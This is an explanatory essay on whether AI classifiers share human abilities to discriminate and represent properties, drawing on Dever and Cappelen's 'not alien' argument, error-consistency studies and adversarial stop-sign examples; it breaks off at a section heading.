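# Whether AI systems fundamentally different from humans can share our abilities to tell things apart and to represent them

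## What does it mean to call AI "fundamentally different, but not alien"?

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the program gives the right output for most of a large collection of examples. Many neural networks are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a set of categories, usually with a probability. A classifier in a car may sort camera images by whether they contain a stop sign. One in a clinic may print "Malignancy chance = 73%" under a photograph of a mole, and one in a bank may turn an applicant's records into a credit score of 550.

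People brake, perform surgery and refuse mortgages on the basis of these outputs, assuming that "malignant" or a credit score of "550" means what a human assessor would mean. Philosophers of language ask whether that assumption is right, and what could make it right, given that the program has no contact with borrowers and no desire for a loan.

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Dever and Cappelen (2024) give a reason for guarded optimism. They write that AI systems are "fundamentally different, but not alien", because at their core they have abilities that people recognize in themselves. The paper appeared in an Oxford handbook in 2024, but its record in PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, dates from January 2022, and its usual example of a language model is GPT-3.

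The phrase comes late in the paper, in a discussion of Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, people could not understand it. He seems to have thought that a lion's form of life is too unlike a human one. But to Dever and Cappelen, lions seem similar to people in many of the ways that matter. Pets are closer still, since they share some of human social life. At the far end of the scale is the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which has nothing that obviously resembles a human goal. AI systems have no clear place on this scale, because they are much less like people than a lion is in some respects and, the two philosophers think, more like people than a dog or a cat is in others.

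### The terms of the argument

A discriminatory capacity is an ability to respond differently to things that have a property and things that lack it. A vending machine that accepts pound coins and rejects washers has one, and so does a person who can smell when milk has gone sour.

A representation is a state that is about something and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) uses a sock as an example of something that is not a representation. The sock is not about anything, so it cannot be true or false. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is about a tower and a city, and it is true because the tower is in the city. A representation's content is what it expresses or stands for. An English speaker who says "It is snowing" and a German speaker who says "Es schneit" at the same place and time express the same content in different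 words.

Metasemantics is the account of why a word, a state or an output has the content it has. On Saul Kripke's view, for example, the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because present uses of it trace back through a chain of earlier uses to the man himself. A meta-metasemantic account would then explain why this chain determines what the name refers to, rather than the description a speaker has in mind. Dever and Cappelen suggest that people use names to pass on and build up information about distant things that they track only imperfectly, and that names serve this purpose better when their reference depends on chains than when it depends on descriptions. Someone whose only belief about Aristotle is that he taught Plato (in fact, Plato taught him) is still talking about Aristotle, and others can still correct the mistake.

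On this picture, contents help explain what creatures say and do. Philosophers call this their theoretical role, and whatever fixes content has to suit that role. The role depends on what the creatures are like. Human contents have the role they have because people have senses, follow particular objects through space and time, trade information and act on evidence. These facts about people could have been different, so it makes sense to ask how many of them hold for a classifier before describing it in terms of content.

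Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, doubts that the extra level is necessary, because a single metasemantics for every possible language would serve the same purpose, with the accounts for people and for AI systems as special cases. The argument can still work without the extra level, since the abilities that people and classifiers share would be a reason to expect one general theory to cover both.

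### The argument in steps

Dever and Cappelen state the argument in a single dense paragraph. Spread out, it runs like this:

1. AI classifiers take in data and discriminate properties. From images, for example, they separate scenes with stop signs from scenes without.
2. The properties are ones that people care about, because people built the systems to be useful: to tell ducks from other things, malignant tumours from benign ones, and good borrowers from bad.
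3. The mechanism behind this is a neural net, and people have neural nets too.
4. So the abilities at the core of these systems are familiar ones.
5. In the human case, contents have their theoretical role partly because of abilities like these.
6. So there is hope of finding theoretical roles for the contents of AI systems, and of using them to work out what the outputs mean.

The last step is only a hope, and the paper uses the word "hopefully" in two consecutive sentences there. Even if the hope comes true, the contents might be alien, meaning that humans do not or cannot express them. The common ground is supposed to help with those contents as well.

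The mechanism in step 3 supports the argument less than it seems to. Lions and dogs have brains that are far closer to a human brain than any program is, so having a neural net cannot make a classifier more like people than a pet is. Software can also tell things apart without a neural net. *Comparing Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM* (2025) concerns software that recognises road signs with a support vector machine, a statistical method that draws a boundary between classes and has no layers of units. Many researchers who study animal minds would not find this odd, because they hold what *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) calls the cognition thesis, that cognition can emerge from many structurally distinct systems if their parts are arranged in the right way. If that is correct, a shared mechanism is at best supporting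 evidence for a shared ability.

The argument therefore depends mostly on step 2. Dogs can tell apart many smells that people cannot, but they don't classify borrowers as high-risk or low-risk. Unlike a dog, a classifier has categories taken from human life, which it gets through training. How training supplies these categories affects how familiar the resulting ability is.

### How a stop-sign detector learns

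A stop-sign detector determines whether a photograph contains a stop sign. It receives the photograph as a list of numbers. *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks* (LeCun, 2011) used colour images of 32 by 32 pixels to classify German road signs. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel.

These numbers enter a first layer of units. In a simple network, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights of its connections, adds up the products, applies a fixed mathematical function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. Training changes the weights. Even the modest credit-scoring network that Cappelen and Dever imagine, with ten layers of 128 units, has about 150,000 connections, each with its own weight.

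The network's final output is one score for each category, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are never negative and add up to 1 (Duke University, *Training Neural Nets* lecture slides). Suppose a network that still has its random starting weights receives a photograph of a stop sign and gives "stop sign" a score of 0.2 and "no stop sign" a score of 1.0. The exponentials are 1.22 and 2.72, so the probability of a stop sign is 1.22 / (1.22 + 2.72), or 0.31, and the network classifies the photograph as "no stop sign".

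This answer is an error because it doesn't match the training label, the category someone assigned to the photograph beforehand. The program compares the network's output with the label and computes a number for how far off it was. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct category. Here that is 1.17, and a fully confident correct answer would bring it down to 0. The program then works out, for every weight in the network, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. Mathematicians call the resulting list of slopes a gradient. ESIEE's course text *Training a Neural Network* explains that the gradient shows which way to move each weight to reduce the error. The program moves every weight a little in that direction. The network might now give the correct category a probability of 0.34, with an error of 1.08, and the program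 goes on to the next photograph.

A single adjustment achieves almost nothing, so training requires a great many. The German road-sign benchmark has 43 classes of sign and, according to *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), 39,209 training images. Programmers commonly run a network through such a set many times.

Only the labels connect the procedure to stop signs. Cappelen and Dever remark of their credit scorer that the same starting program, given different examples and target answers, could have ended up sorting people by political affiliation or favourite film. The human categories in step 2 therefore enter the network through human labels, and training favours any pattern in the pixels that separates the photographs people labelled one way from those they labelled the other. The pattern may be what a driver would call the look of a stop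 sign, or it may be something else that happens to separate the two groups. The 2021 book calls it "property S" to avoid assuming that it is the property of being a stop sign.

This does not refute step 2, since the designers did want a stop-sign detector and chose the examples and labels accordingly. But the property the network picks out may differ from the one they wanted it to pick out. The product's usefulness rules out such a difference only to the extent that picking out the wrong property would have made the product useless.

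### How different is "fundamentally different"?

Dever and Cappelen concede that an AI system of this kind plausibly has no beliefs or desires, no appetites or fears, and no direct control over a physical body. Their earlier book lists more differences. The units of an artificial network are not biological, process inputs differently from nerve cells, and differ in number, arrangement and how they respond to feedback. The programs lack human emotions and sensory experiences, though they have a speed and accuracy that humans lack. They also had no childhood and did not learn a language as children do.

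AI systems also differ from people in their range of tasks. An image classifier may have only two categories, cat and dog, and apply them only to photographs, whereas people apply an enormous number of concepts to almost anything. Cappelen and Dever add that programs split into smaller programs and merge into larger ones, so it can be hard to say which of them has the content. Programs are also made by people, usually for one purpose. This sets them apart from us, but step 2 also relies on it, since nobody designed dogs to care about credit.

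Dever and Cappelen also concede in a footnote that calling a brain a neural net describes only part of it, because brains work with neurotransmitters and hormones, which artificial networks do not have. They reply that an important structural similarity remains alongside this important dissimilarity, and that the similarity is enough for their point. It may be enough if their point is just that brains and artificial networks have something in common, but it would not be enough to show that an artificial network and a visual system pick out stop signs in the same way.

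Despite its many differences from humans, an AI system can be "not alien" in the sense that people have somewhere to start in interpreting it. The 2024 paper is about finding that starting point. The authors have not used the word "alien" consistently. In 2021 they wrote that "the aliens are already among us", but added that these aliens are also familiar, because people built them. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) introduce large language models as "philosophical aliens". These descriptions contradict "not alien" less than they seem to, because a system can be alien in its materials and history and still offer people a way to begin interpreting it.

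The 2025 book abandons one of the concessions, at least for chatbots. Its thesis is that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires, "on par with humans" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). The book also reprints the paper on alien content, but without the part on metasemantics, which contained the "not alien" argument. An interpreter has far more evidence to use with an agent that has beliefs and desires than with a system that can only tell things apart. A stop-sign detector can't answer questions or hold conversations, so the argument from shared discriminatory capacities still matters for systems of that kind.

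Eklund gives the differences more weight. He compares AI systems with Swampman, a creature imagined by the philosopher Donald Davidson that is molecule for molecule the same as a human being but came into existence by a fluke and has no past. Swampman seems to have thoughts because he is deeply similar to people. AI systems are less similar, and there is another explanation for why they appear to have content, which is that people find it convenient to treat them as if they did. The comparison shows that the kind of similarity matters. Swampman has the same internal makeup as a human and lacks only a history, while a classifier has very little of either. If the argument is sound, the classifier shares an ability with people.

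### Four ways to share an ability

The word "familiar", as applied to the abilities in step 4, could mean several things. For example, a driver and a detector might both be able to tell stop signs from everything else.

An AI that is fundamentally different from humans but not alien will at least agree with them on ordinary cases. Both will sort a thousand everyday street scenes almost identically. Classifiers had reached this stage by 2011, when LeCun reported 98.97 per cent correct for the network and 98.81 per cent for people in the competition on the German traffic sign benchmark. *Comparing Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM* lists later networks at 99.46, 99.71 and 99.91 per cent.

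Accuracy figures do not show whether the driver and the detector make the same errors. Suppose that both of the 2011 figures held for one set of 10,000 images, so that the network misread 103 of them and a typical person misread 119. The 103 could all be among the 119, in which case the network would have trouble only with signs that also trouble the person, such as those that are faded or half hidden by a branch. Or the two sets of errors might not overlap at all, and the network would fail on signs that the person reads without difficulty.

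A driver and a detector may also agree on what is a stop sign but rely on different cues. A driver goes by the eight sides, the red and the word STOP. If every stop sign in the training photographs stood at a junction, a detector could do well by responding to kerbs and crossing roads. To find out which cues an observer uses, an experimenter has to separate cues that normally occur together, for instance by photographing a stop sign in the middle of a field. Two observers that use the same cues will tend to make the same errors, since a misleading cue will mislead both. It is less safe to infer shared cues from shared errors, because both observers may fail on a photograph that is simply too dark.

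Two systems can also share an internal ordering of similarities. To a driver, a stop sign may seem more like a no-entry sign than like a red balloon. In a network, each image produces a pattern of activity in the units, and some of these patterns are closer together than others. Two systems can both separate stop signs from everything else but arrange the things within each group quite differently. If their arrangements match as well, they have much more in common than a single yes-or-no distinction.

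The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a system's behaviour, its internal representations and its mechanisms. Verdicts and errors are behaviour, while the ordering of similarities concerns what is inside the system. Cues lie somewhere between, since experimenters watch behaviour to discover what it depends on. Eklund takes up a debate about language that involves a similar distinction. Gabe Dupre, a philosopher of linguistics, argues that engineers train deep-learning systems to reproduce human performance, and that performance does not directly reflect competence, the underlying system of rules that helps to produce it. Two speakers, or two sign readers, could perform equally well with different competences.

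Dever and Cappelen do not say which of these kinds of sharing they need. Their wording fits the weakest, because a system that distinguishes ducks from other things need only tell them apart correctly. They treat usefulness as evidence that the properties are human ones, but usefulness requires little more, since a hospital benefits from correct verdicts on tumours however the program reaches them. The hope in step 6 seems to require more. If someone wants to know what "stop sign" means as the output for a strange photograph, it helps little that the network and a driver agree about normal ones. It would help more to know that they make mistakes on the same cases, use the same features, or find the same things similar. If they share only their verdicts on ordinary cases, the task people set the network is familiar, but the ability it uses to perform that task may still be strange to them.

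## Do networks make the same mistakes as people?

Two observers can be equally accurate while using different strategies. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list by different methods but always produce identical output, so nobody could tell them apart by their output. Observers who recognise objects always make some mistakes, which experimenters can compare. Observers who rely on the same cues tend to err on the same items, so unrelated mistakes are a sign of different strategies.

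Shared mistakes would also help people interpret a network. Someone who knows that a stop-sign detector fails on the signs that people misread has some idea when to distrust it. They also have a reason to think that when it labels an odd photograph "stop sign", the photo shows something that would look like a stop sign to a person.

### Error consistency

Suppose a person and a model each classify the same 100 photographs. The person is right on 80 and the model on 90. Both are right on 76, and both are wrong on 6.

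| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

On 82 photographs they are either both right or both wrong, so their observed agreement is 0.82. Most of this would happen even if their errors had nothing to do with each other. In that case the probability that both were right on a photograph would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, and the probability that both were wrong would be 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. The expected agreement is therefore 0.74. Error consistency, which Geirhos and his co-authors took over from a statistic called Cohen's kappa, is the agreement beyond this level as a fraction of the most there could be:

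kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here kappa is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. A kappa of 0 means the errors overlap as much as chance would predict, and a negative value means they overlap less. A kappa of 1 means the two observers err on exactly the same items. In the example, chance would produce two shared errors, and there were six. Kappa does not depend on what the wrong answers were. If the person took a blurred cat for a dog and the model took it for a truck, that still counts as a shared error.

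Even if all 10 of the model's errors in this example had been among the person's 20, kappa would have been 0.62, not 1. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains that any gap in accuracy caps kappa in this way, so a network that is much better than people at a task will look unlike them partly for that reason. Kappa is easier to interpret when two observers are equally accurate. It is then the share of answers that one observer would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the agreement between them.

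As accuracy nears 100 per cent, kappa becomes hard to interpret. If neither observer makes an error, the formula divides zero by zero. If only one is perfect, kappa is 0 whatever the other's accuracy. When both are nearly perfect, a single image can decide the result. Two observers who each miss one photograph in 100 have a kappa of 1 if they miss the same one and about −0.01 if they don't. At the accuracies reached in the 2011 German road-sign competition, for example, unrelated errors by the network and a person would coincide about once in 10,000 images.

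Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 images, hard enough that accuracy is about 75 per cent and never above 90. They calculate that even with 400 images, the margin of error around a kappa is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and networks in the best-known data. To make pictures hard enough, experimenters blur them, add noise or remove everything but the outline, and show them briefly. Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from pictures like these, and applying it to a clear photograph of a road assumes that the strategies they reveal are also used there.

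### Early results

An early sign that networks and people use different features came from pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people name either the shape or the surface, they name the shape 96 per cent of the time. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, tended to go by the surface. Robert Geirhos and others described this texture bias in 2019, and *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as one of the main differences between human and machine vision.

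Geirhos and colleagues then compared people's errors with those of 16 convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters that respond to local patterns. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. They agreed with one another well beyond chance about which pictures were hard, and the networks agreed with one another even more. But agreement beyond chance (kappa) between the networks and the people was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

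A larger set of tests, called model-vs-human, followed in 2021 and covered 52 networks and 17 kinds of altered image. Klein and colleagues added margins of error to its results and still found that people are more consistent with one another than the networks are with people. Most of the differences between networks fell within the margins of error, so rankings of networks by how human-like they are are not very reliable.

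Training on human labels does not seem to pass on human mistakes. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes 13 classifiers trained on small photographs labelled by online workers, who were wrong about one time in six. All 13 classifiers were more accurate than the workers, scoring 84.5 to 90 per cent compared with the workers' 82 or so. The classifiers made similar mistakes to one another, even when trained on different workers' labels, but their mistakes differed from the workers'. On images where the classifiers had little confidence, their accuracy dropped sharply, while the workers' accuracy barely changed.

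The training methods partly explain this, because engineers had designed them to discount labelling errors, and some of the workers' errors were probably due to haste. But photographs that people disagreed about or took a long time over tended to be harder for the classifiers too, although many other images were hard only for the classifiers.

### Distortions graded by human difficulty

How hard a distorted image is for people depends on both the type of distortion and its strength, and a light blur may be easier than a slight loss of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore regraded the model-vs-human images by their effect on people. They measured how far each of 65 conditions, each one type of distortion at one strength, lowered human accuracy compared with undistorted images. The conditions fell into four groups: about as easy as clear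 images, moderately hard, very hard, and so degraded that people could only guess. They left the last group out of the comparison because guessing gives a model nothing to match.

The study covered 31 models of three types: convolutional networks; vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other; and vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text. The scores combined kappa with a stricter measure, which was how often a model and a person gave the same wrong answer when both got an image wrong. Each score was then divided by the score that people reach with one another.

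The vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks came closer to people than vision transformers did on moderately hard images, but vision transformers came closer on very hard ones. Under heavy blur or noise, the error consistency of convolutional networks fell almost to zero. (The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for these two types, but its results and abstract match the one given here.) Vision transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on clear images, so higher accuracy did not bring more human-like errors.

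Xu and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because severe damage to a picture removes the fine detail that a network relying on texture needs. When the damage is mild, shape and texture still go together, so the network will often give the same answer as a person who relies on shape. If this is correct, they agreed on easier pictures partly because their different cues happened to coincide, and that agreement does not show how the same network will handle a picture taken in fog.

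No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. One person's error on a distorted image predicted another person's response better than it predicted any model's. Models did sometimes give the same wrong category as people, which suggests that they use some of the same features.

### Silhouettes and newer models

The models in that study are old by the standards of late 2026. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini series. It examined grouping, the way a viewer organises the parts of a scene into wholes, through four tasks: naming an object from its black silhouette, picking the odd one out of three colours, picking the odd one out of three objects, and counting the differently coloured sets of points in a chart. Only the silhouette task allowed a comparison with human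 errors, because ten people had already classified the same pictures and their individual answers were public.

The people identified 72 per cent of 80 silhouettes correctly, and 34 of the 45 models did better. The average kappa between two people was 0.489. Four of those 34 models reached that level: Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.59, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5, at 0.49 to 0.54. The other 30 had a median of 78 per cent of the human level. Accuracy again predicted kappa poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6, at 81 per cent against 78, but its kappa was only 0.33.

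This may not conflict with the finding that no model comes near human agreement, because none of the four models was in the earlier study, whose vision-language models were versions of CLIP and a similar system called BLIP. The pictures also matter. A silhouette has no texture to mislead a network with a texture bias, so the network has to use the outline, as people do. Older networks benefit from this too. A version of CLIP reached 93 per cent of the human level on the silhouettes, while the larger version that Wolff and colleagues tested reached about 65 per cent on the full range of model-vs-human images. Neither study tested the newest models on the 65 distortions, so they might do much better there than CLIP did.

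The result for the four leading models is also less certain than it looks, because 80 images are far fewer than the recommended 1,000 and the values for individual pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Athreya and Malladi describe the four models as level with people, not above them. Their findings still show that a system with no human body or childhood can make human-like errors, at least on one task.

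This similarity in errors does not carry over to other tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 made the most human-like errors on silhouettes, but when it had to pick the odd one out of three objects, it agreed with people only 40 per cent of the time. Always picking the first object would have scored 39 per cent. *GestaltBench* (2026), a different test of grouping, showed a much wider gap between people and models. Viewers had to combine local cues into a whole figure, and seven people averaged 66 per cent. No model had a median score above about 8 per cent across the test's 12 families of pictures, though the best model beat the people on one family by 88 per cent to 71.

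### How much of the gap comes from the input?

When a person sees a picture for a fifth of a second, the optics of the eye and the early stages of vision pass on mainly its coarse structure, whereas a network receives every pixel. Wolff and colleagues asked how much of the difference in errors this could explain. They had noticed that Imagen, an image generator that held the record for human-like errors, shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it. Other researchers had credited its record to the way generators learn.

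In one experiment, an unchanged version of CLIP classified pictures that had been blurred first. Its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. Its preference for shape over texture rose from 60 to 96 per cent, the same as the human figure. A filter based on earlier measurements of what the human eye can detect in a brief glance worked about as well, which makes it unlikely that the amount of blur just happened to suit these pictures.

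Some of the rise in kappa may have come only from the change in accuracy. Blurring lowered the network's accuracy from 78 per cent to 72, the same as people's, and the maximum possible kappa is higher when the accuracies match. Even so, much of the apparent difference in strategy seems to have been a difference in how clearly the network and people saw the pictures. This is encouraging for the claim that AI is "not alien", because an interpreter can allow for a difference in eyesight more easily than for a difference in what counts as a dog.

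The same work also shows that accuracy conflicts with likeness to people. On these images the highest possible error consistency with people is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67 per cent. As accuracy approaches 100 per cent, the highest possible value falls to zero. Wolff and colleagues think the arithmetic is only part of the conflict, because a machine that outperforms people must be using features that people do not use. A clinic wants a classifier that avoids the errors doctors make, and every such improvement makes the classifier's record of mistakes less like a doctor's. This weighs against Dever and Cappelen's argument, which infers from the usefulness of AI systems that what they pick out is familiar to us.

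How human a network's mistakes are depends on what it was trained to do, as well as on its eyesight. An ordinary classifier learns only which label goes with an image, while a generative model learns what images are like. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the network design and the data fixed and varied only the balance between these two goals. They compared the resulting models with people in six ways, including error consistency and preference for shape, and each time the most human-like model lay between the extremes. So the fact that a system is a neural net, which Dever and Cappelen offer as part of the common ground, does not settle how human its mistakes will be.

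### Pictures without a right answer

Kappa depends on who is right, so differences in accuracy always complicate it. Ambiguous pictures avoid this problem. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to blend the descriptions "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30 to 70 per cent rabbit. They showed the 300 resulting pictures to 19 people and eight ImageNet classifiers, and worked out the blend at which each person and classifier was equally likely to answer "duck" or "rabbit".

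People switched to "rabbit" at 47 to 49 per cent rabbit, depending on how closely the generator had followed the description. The classifiers switched sooner, at between 36 and 46 per cent, and most of them switched more abruptly. A second experiment, with elephants and rabbits and 20 other people, showed a similar but smaller difference. The design of the network had little effect, even for one modelled on the brain's visual system.

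The halfway blend is only a setting on the generator, so the classifiers were not making an error by switching early. The labels may also have contributed to the early switch, because ImageNet has no general category for ducks. Hu and colleagues had to use "drake" and "red-breasted merganser" for the duck and three kinds of rabbit and hare for the rabbit, and a picture of a generic duck may fit neither duck label well. Still, people and classifiers both moved steadily from "duck" to "rabbit" as the blend changed. They seem to have responded to the same variation but drawn the line in different places, much as two people may disagree about where blue becomes green. This difference is far smaller than a kappa of zero would suggest, and an interpreter could measure it and correct for it.

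### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

The strongest models of late 2026 can answer questions about a picture, so researchers can look for their mistakes on clear images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions, most of them about images, that are simple for people but had been failed by at least one model. One of them is to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants, and at least three out of four people had solved the original question in each family.

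The five best of 18 models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts. They did worse when they had to be right on all four attempts at each of a family's four variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra managed this for 92 per cent of families, and the top five averaged 86 per cent. Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The largest groups were mistakes about a position, direction or path, at 31 per cent, and miscounts, at 23 per cent. An AI model sorted the errors by cause, so the shares are approximate, but a second model produced almost the same total.

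More reasoning hardly helped with these errors. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for complete reliability fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only by 3 on visual ones. The models seem to lose the relevant detail when they process the image, so reasoning cannot recover it.

The kinds of question that were hard also differed between people and models. People did best on the visual questions, scoring 84 per cent, and worst on the mathematical ones, scoring 76 per cent. The models scored 83 per cent on the visual questions and 98 per cent on the mathematical ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between people's and models' scores was −0.64, so the categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people,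 but the models almost never got it wrong. The two sets of questions were not identical, and the questions were chosen to make models fail, so the percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The reversed order is harder to dismiss, because the five models used in choosing the questions showed it on the same set that people had answered.

Some of the failures were common to many models. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. This recalls the convolutional networks of 2020, which resembled one another more than they resembled people. Results on other tests are mixed. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 items on visual perception, and the eight models tested before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra all failed the same 461 in every run. *HumanVQA* (2026), by contrast, had 518 questions that at least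 85 per cent of participants answered correctly. All eleven strong models solved 261 of these, only two were missed by nine or more models, and the failures on the rest were scattered. So on questions that weren't chosen for being hard for machines, a strong model usually agrees with people, and when it doesn't, another model often does.

A single model's failures are hard to foresee from a human point of view, which is a problem for anyone trying to interpret it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the models scored 89 per cent on questions that all four people had solved and 93 per cent on questions that one of the four had missed. When a person finds a picture easy, that is a reason to trust another person's answer about it, but among these questions it was no reason to trust a model's answer.

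## What do altered images of stop signs show?

The mistakes described so far came from pictures that were blurred, incomplete or awkward. Researchers can also deliberately alter a clear picture so that a network changes its answer while people still see the same thing. Such pictures matter to Dever and Cappelen's argument because they used them in 2021 to question whether a stop-sign detector really detects stop signs.

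### Property S

Cappelen and Dever argue that training a stop sign detector establishes only that it responds to property S, whatever separates most of the training photographs with stop signs from most of those without. S is presumably a very complicated relation among pixel values, and there may be no way to express it in a human language. Training alone gives no reason to expect that the next photograph of a stop sign will have S. They are replying to an objection an engineer might raise, that nobody needs to ask what the detector's blinking light means because the light is good evidence that a stop sign is ahead.

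In an invented example, two very simple detectors learn from four photographs. The first blinks if at least 50 per cent of the object in the middle of the picture is red. The second blinks if it finds at least six of a stop sign's eight edges.

| Photograph | Red | Edges found | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: new stop sign | 80% | 8 | blinks | blinks |
| Training: faded stop sign | 60% | 7 | blinks | blinks |
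| Training: blue parking sign | 0% | 4 | stays dark | stays dark |
| Training: yellow warning sign | 10% | 4 | stays dark | stays dark |
| New: red balloon | 95% | 0 | blinks | stays dark |
| New: stop sign covered in snow | 20% | 8 | stays dark | blinks |

Both detectors classify all four training photographs correctly, so those photographs give no reason to prefer one over the other. The detectors disagree about the balloon and the snowy sign. A programmer could add the balloon to the training photographs to rule out the first detector, but countless other rules would still fit all five photographs. Far more rules would fit a real training set. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 possible values for each of its numbers, can take about 10^7,398 forms, and the German road-sign benchmark has only 39,209 labelled training images.

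Real networks diverge in this way too. Cappelen and Dever point out that two networks trained on the same data, with some randomness in the training, can draw slightly different distinctions among new cases. They conclude that the two networks detect different properties. These properties might even be radically different, though the networks have so far classified only a few pictures differently.

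The argument has some gaps. Engineers do have evidence about new cases, because they test a network on photographs kept out of training. If it classifies 99 per cent of those correctly, then S goes with stop signs in new photographs too, at least in those taken in the same way. Cappelen and Dever also hold that the causal connection between S and the output displaces the one people wanted, between stop signs and the output. But these can be two links in one chain, in which the sign causes the pattern in the pixels and the pattern causes the blink. Human verdicts also depend on patterns of light in the eye, and nobody concludes that people detect those patterns instead of signs. The important question is how easily the link between the sign and the pattern breaks.

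### Changes that people ignore

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network changes its answer, though people usually keep theirs. In the best-known case, a network correctly classifies a photograph of a panda, then classifies it as a gibbon after a faint pattern is added. The change is too small for an ordinary image file to store, because it is less than one step on the file's 256-step scale.

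Some alterations that fool a network are easy to see. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Kevin Eykholt and others stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The network they attacked then gave the wrong answer they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. Their target was a classifier, which only has to name a sign. Other researchers soon replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which concerns detectors, systems that also have to find the sign in the scene.

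These results are nearly a decade old and do not measure how well the cars or vision models of late 2026 would recognize stop signs with stickers on them. Networks have become harder to fool as their training sets have grown, but researchers are still studying the phenomenon, and *Humanity's First Exam* showed that the strongest models of 2026 make visual errors even on unaltered pictures. The old cases are enough for the philosophical question because they concern systems of exactly the kind that Cappelen and Dever describe.

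We naturally say that the network misclassified the stickered sign. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) define adversarial examples as inputs that cause a mistake, and insist that a mistake is different from a departure from human judgement. Whether a number is prime, for example, doesn't depend on what people think. They find mistakes harder to define for pictures, and simply assume that a small alteration leaves the true category unchanged.

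Cappelen and Dever argue that a blink, or its absence, is a mistake only if the light was supposed to indicate stop signs. Someone who will say only what the detector responds to, and not what the light means, therefore cannot call either one a mistake. On that view, the stickers show what S is, or at least that S is not the property of being a stop sign.

### Fooled, or never able?

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, but people who fall for it can still compare most lines by eye. A stop sign with stickers on it might be a similar illusion for the network. If so, the network can recognise stop signs, but unusual conditions prevent it from doing so. Or it may never have had our ability, and the stickers reveal that it was using a different one that happened to give the same answers on ordinary roads.

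The psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued that comparisons of people and machines should separate what a system does (its performance) from what it knows (its competence). Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) apply this distinction to vision in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. People have limited attention and blurred vision away from the centre of gaze, and they learn in a moving, three-dimensional world. Networks typically learn from still photographs. These differences may affect what each system does without reflecting a difference in what it knows.

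If a failure is only one of performance, removing the special condition that caused it should restore the right answer. According to *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), slightly rotating or resizing an image with the faintest kind of alteration is normally enough to restore the original classification. The stickers, however, still caused misclassification when seen from a moving vehicle at changing distances and angles.

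Human performance is also limited here. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anybody could find the gibbon in the altered panda, but they attribute this to the eye's inability to resolve such a faint pattern. The failure does not necessarily mean that people and networks represent the appearance of gibbons differently. Altered images are therefore most informative when people can clearly see the alteration.

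### Can people guess the network's answer?

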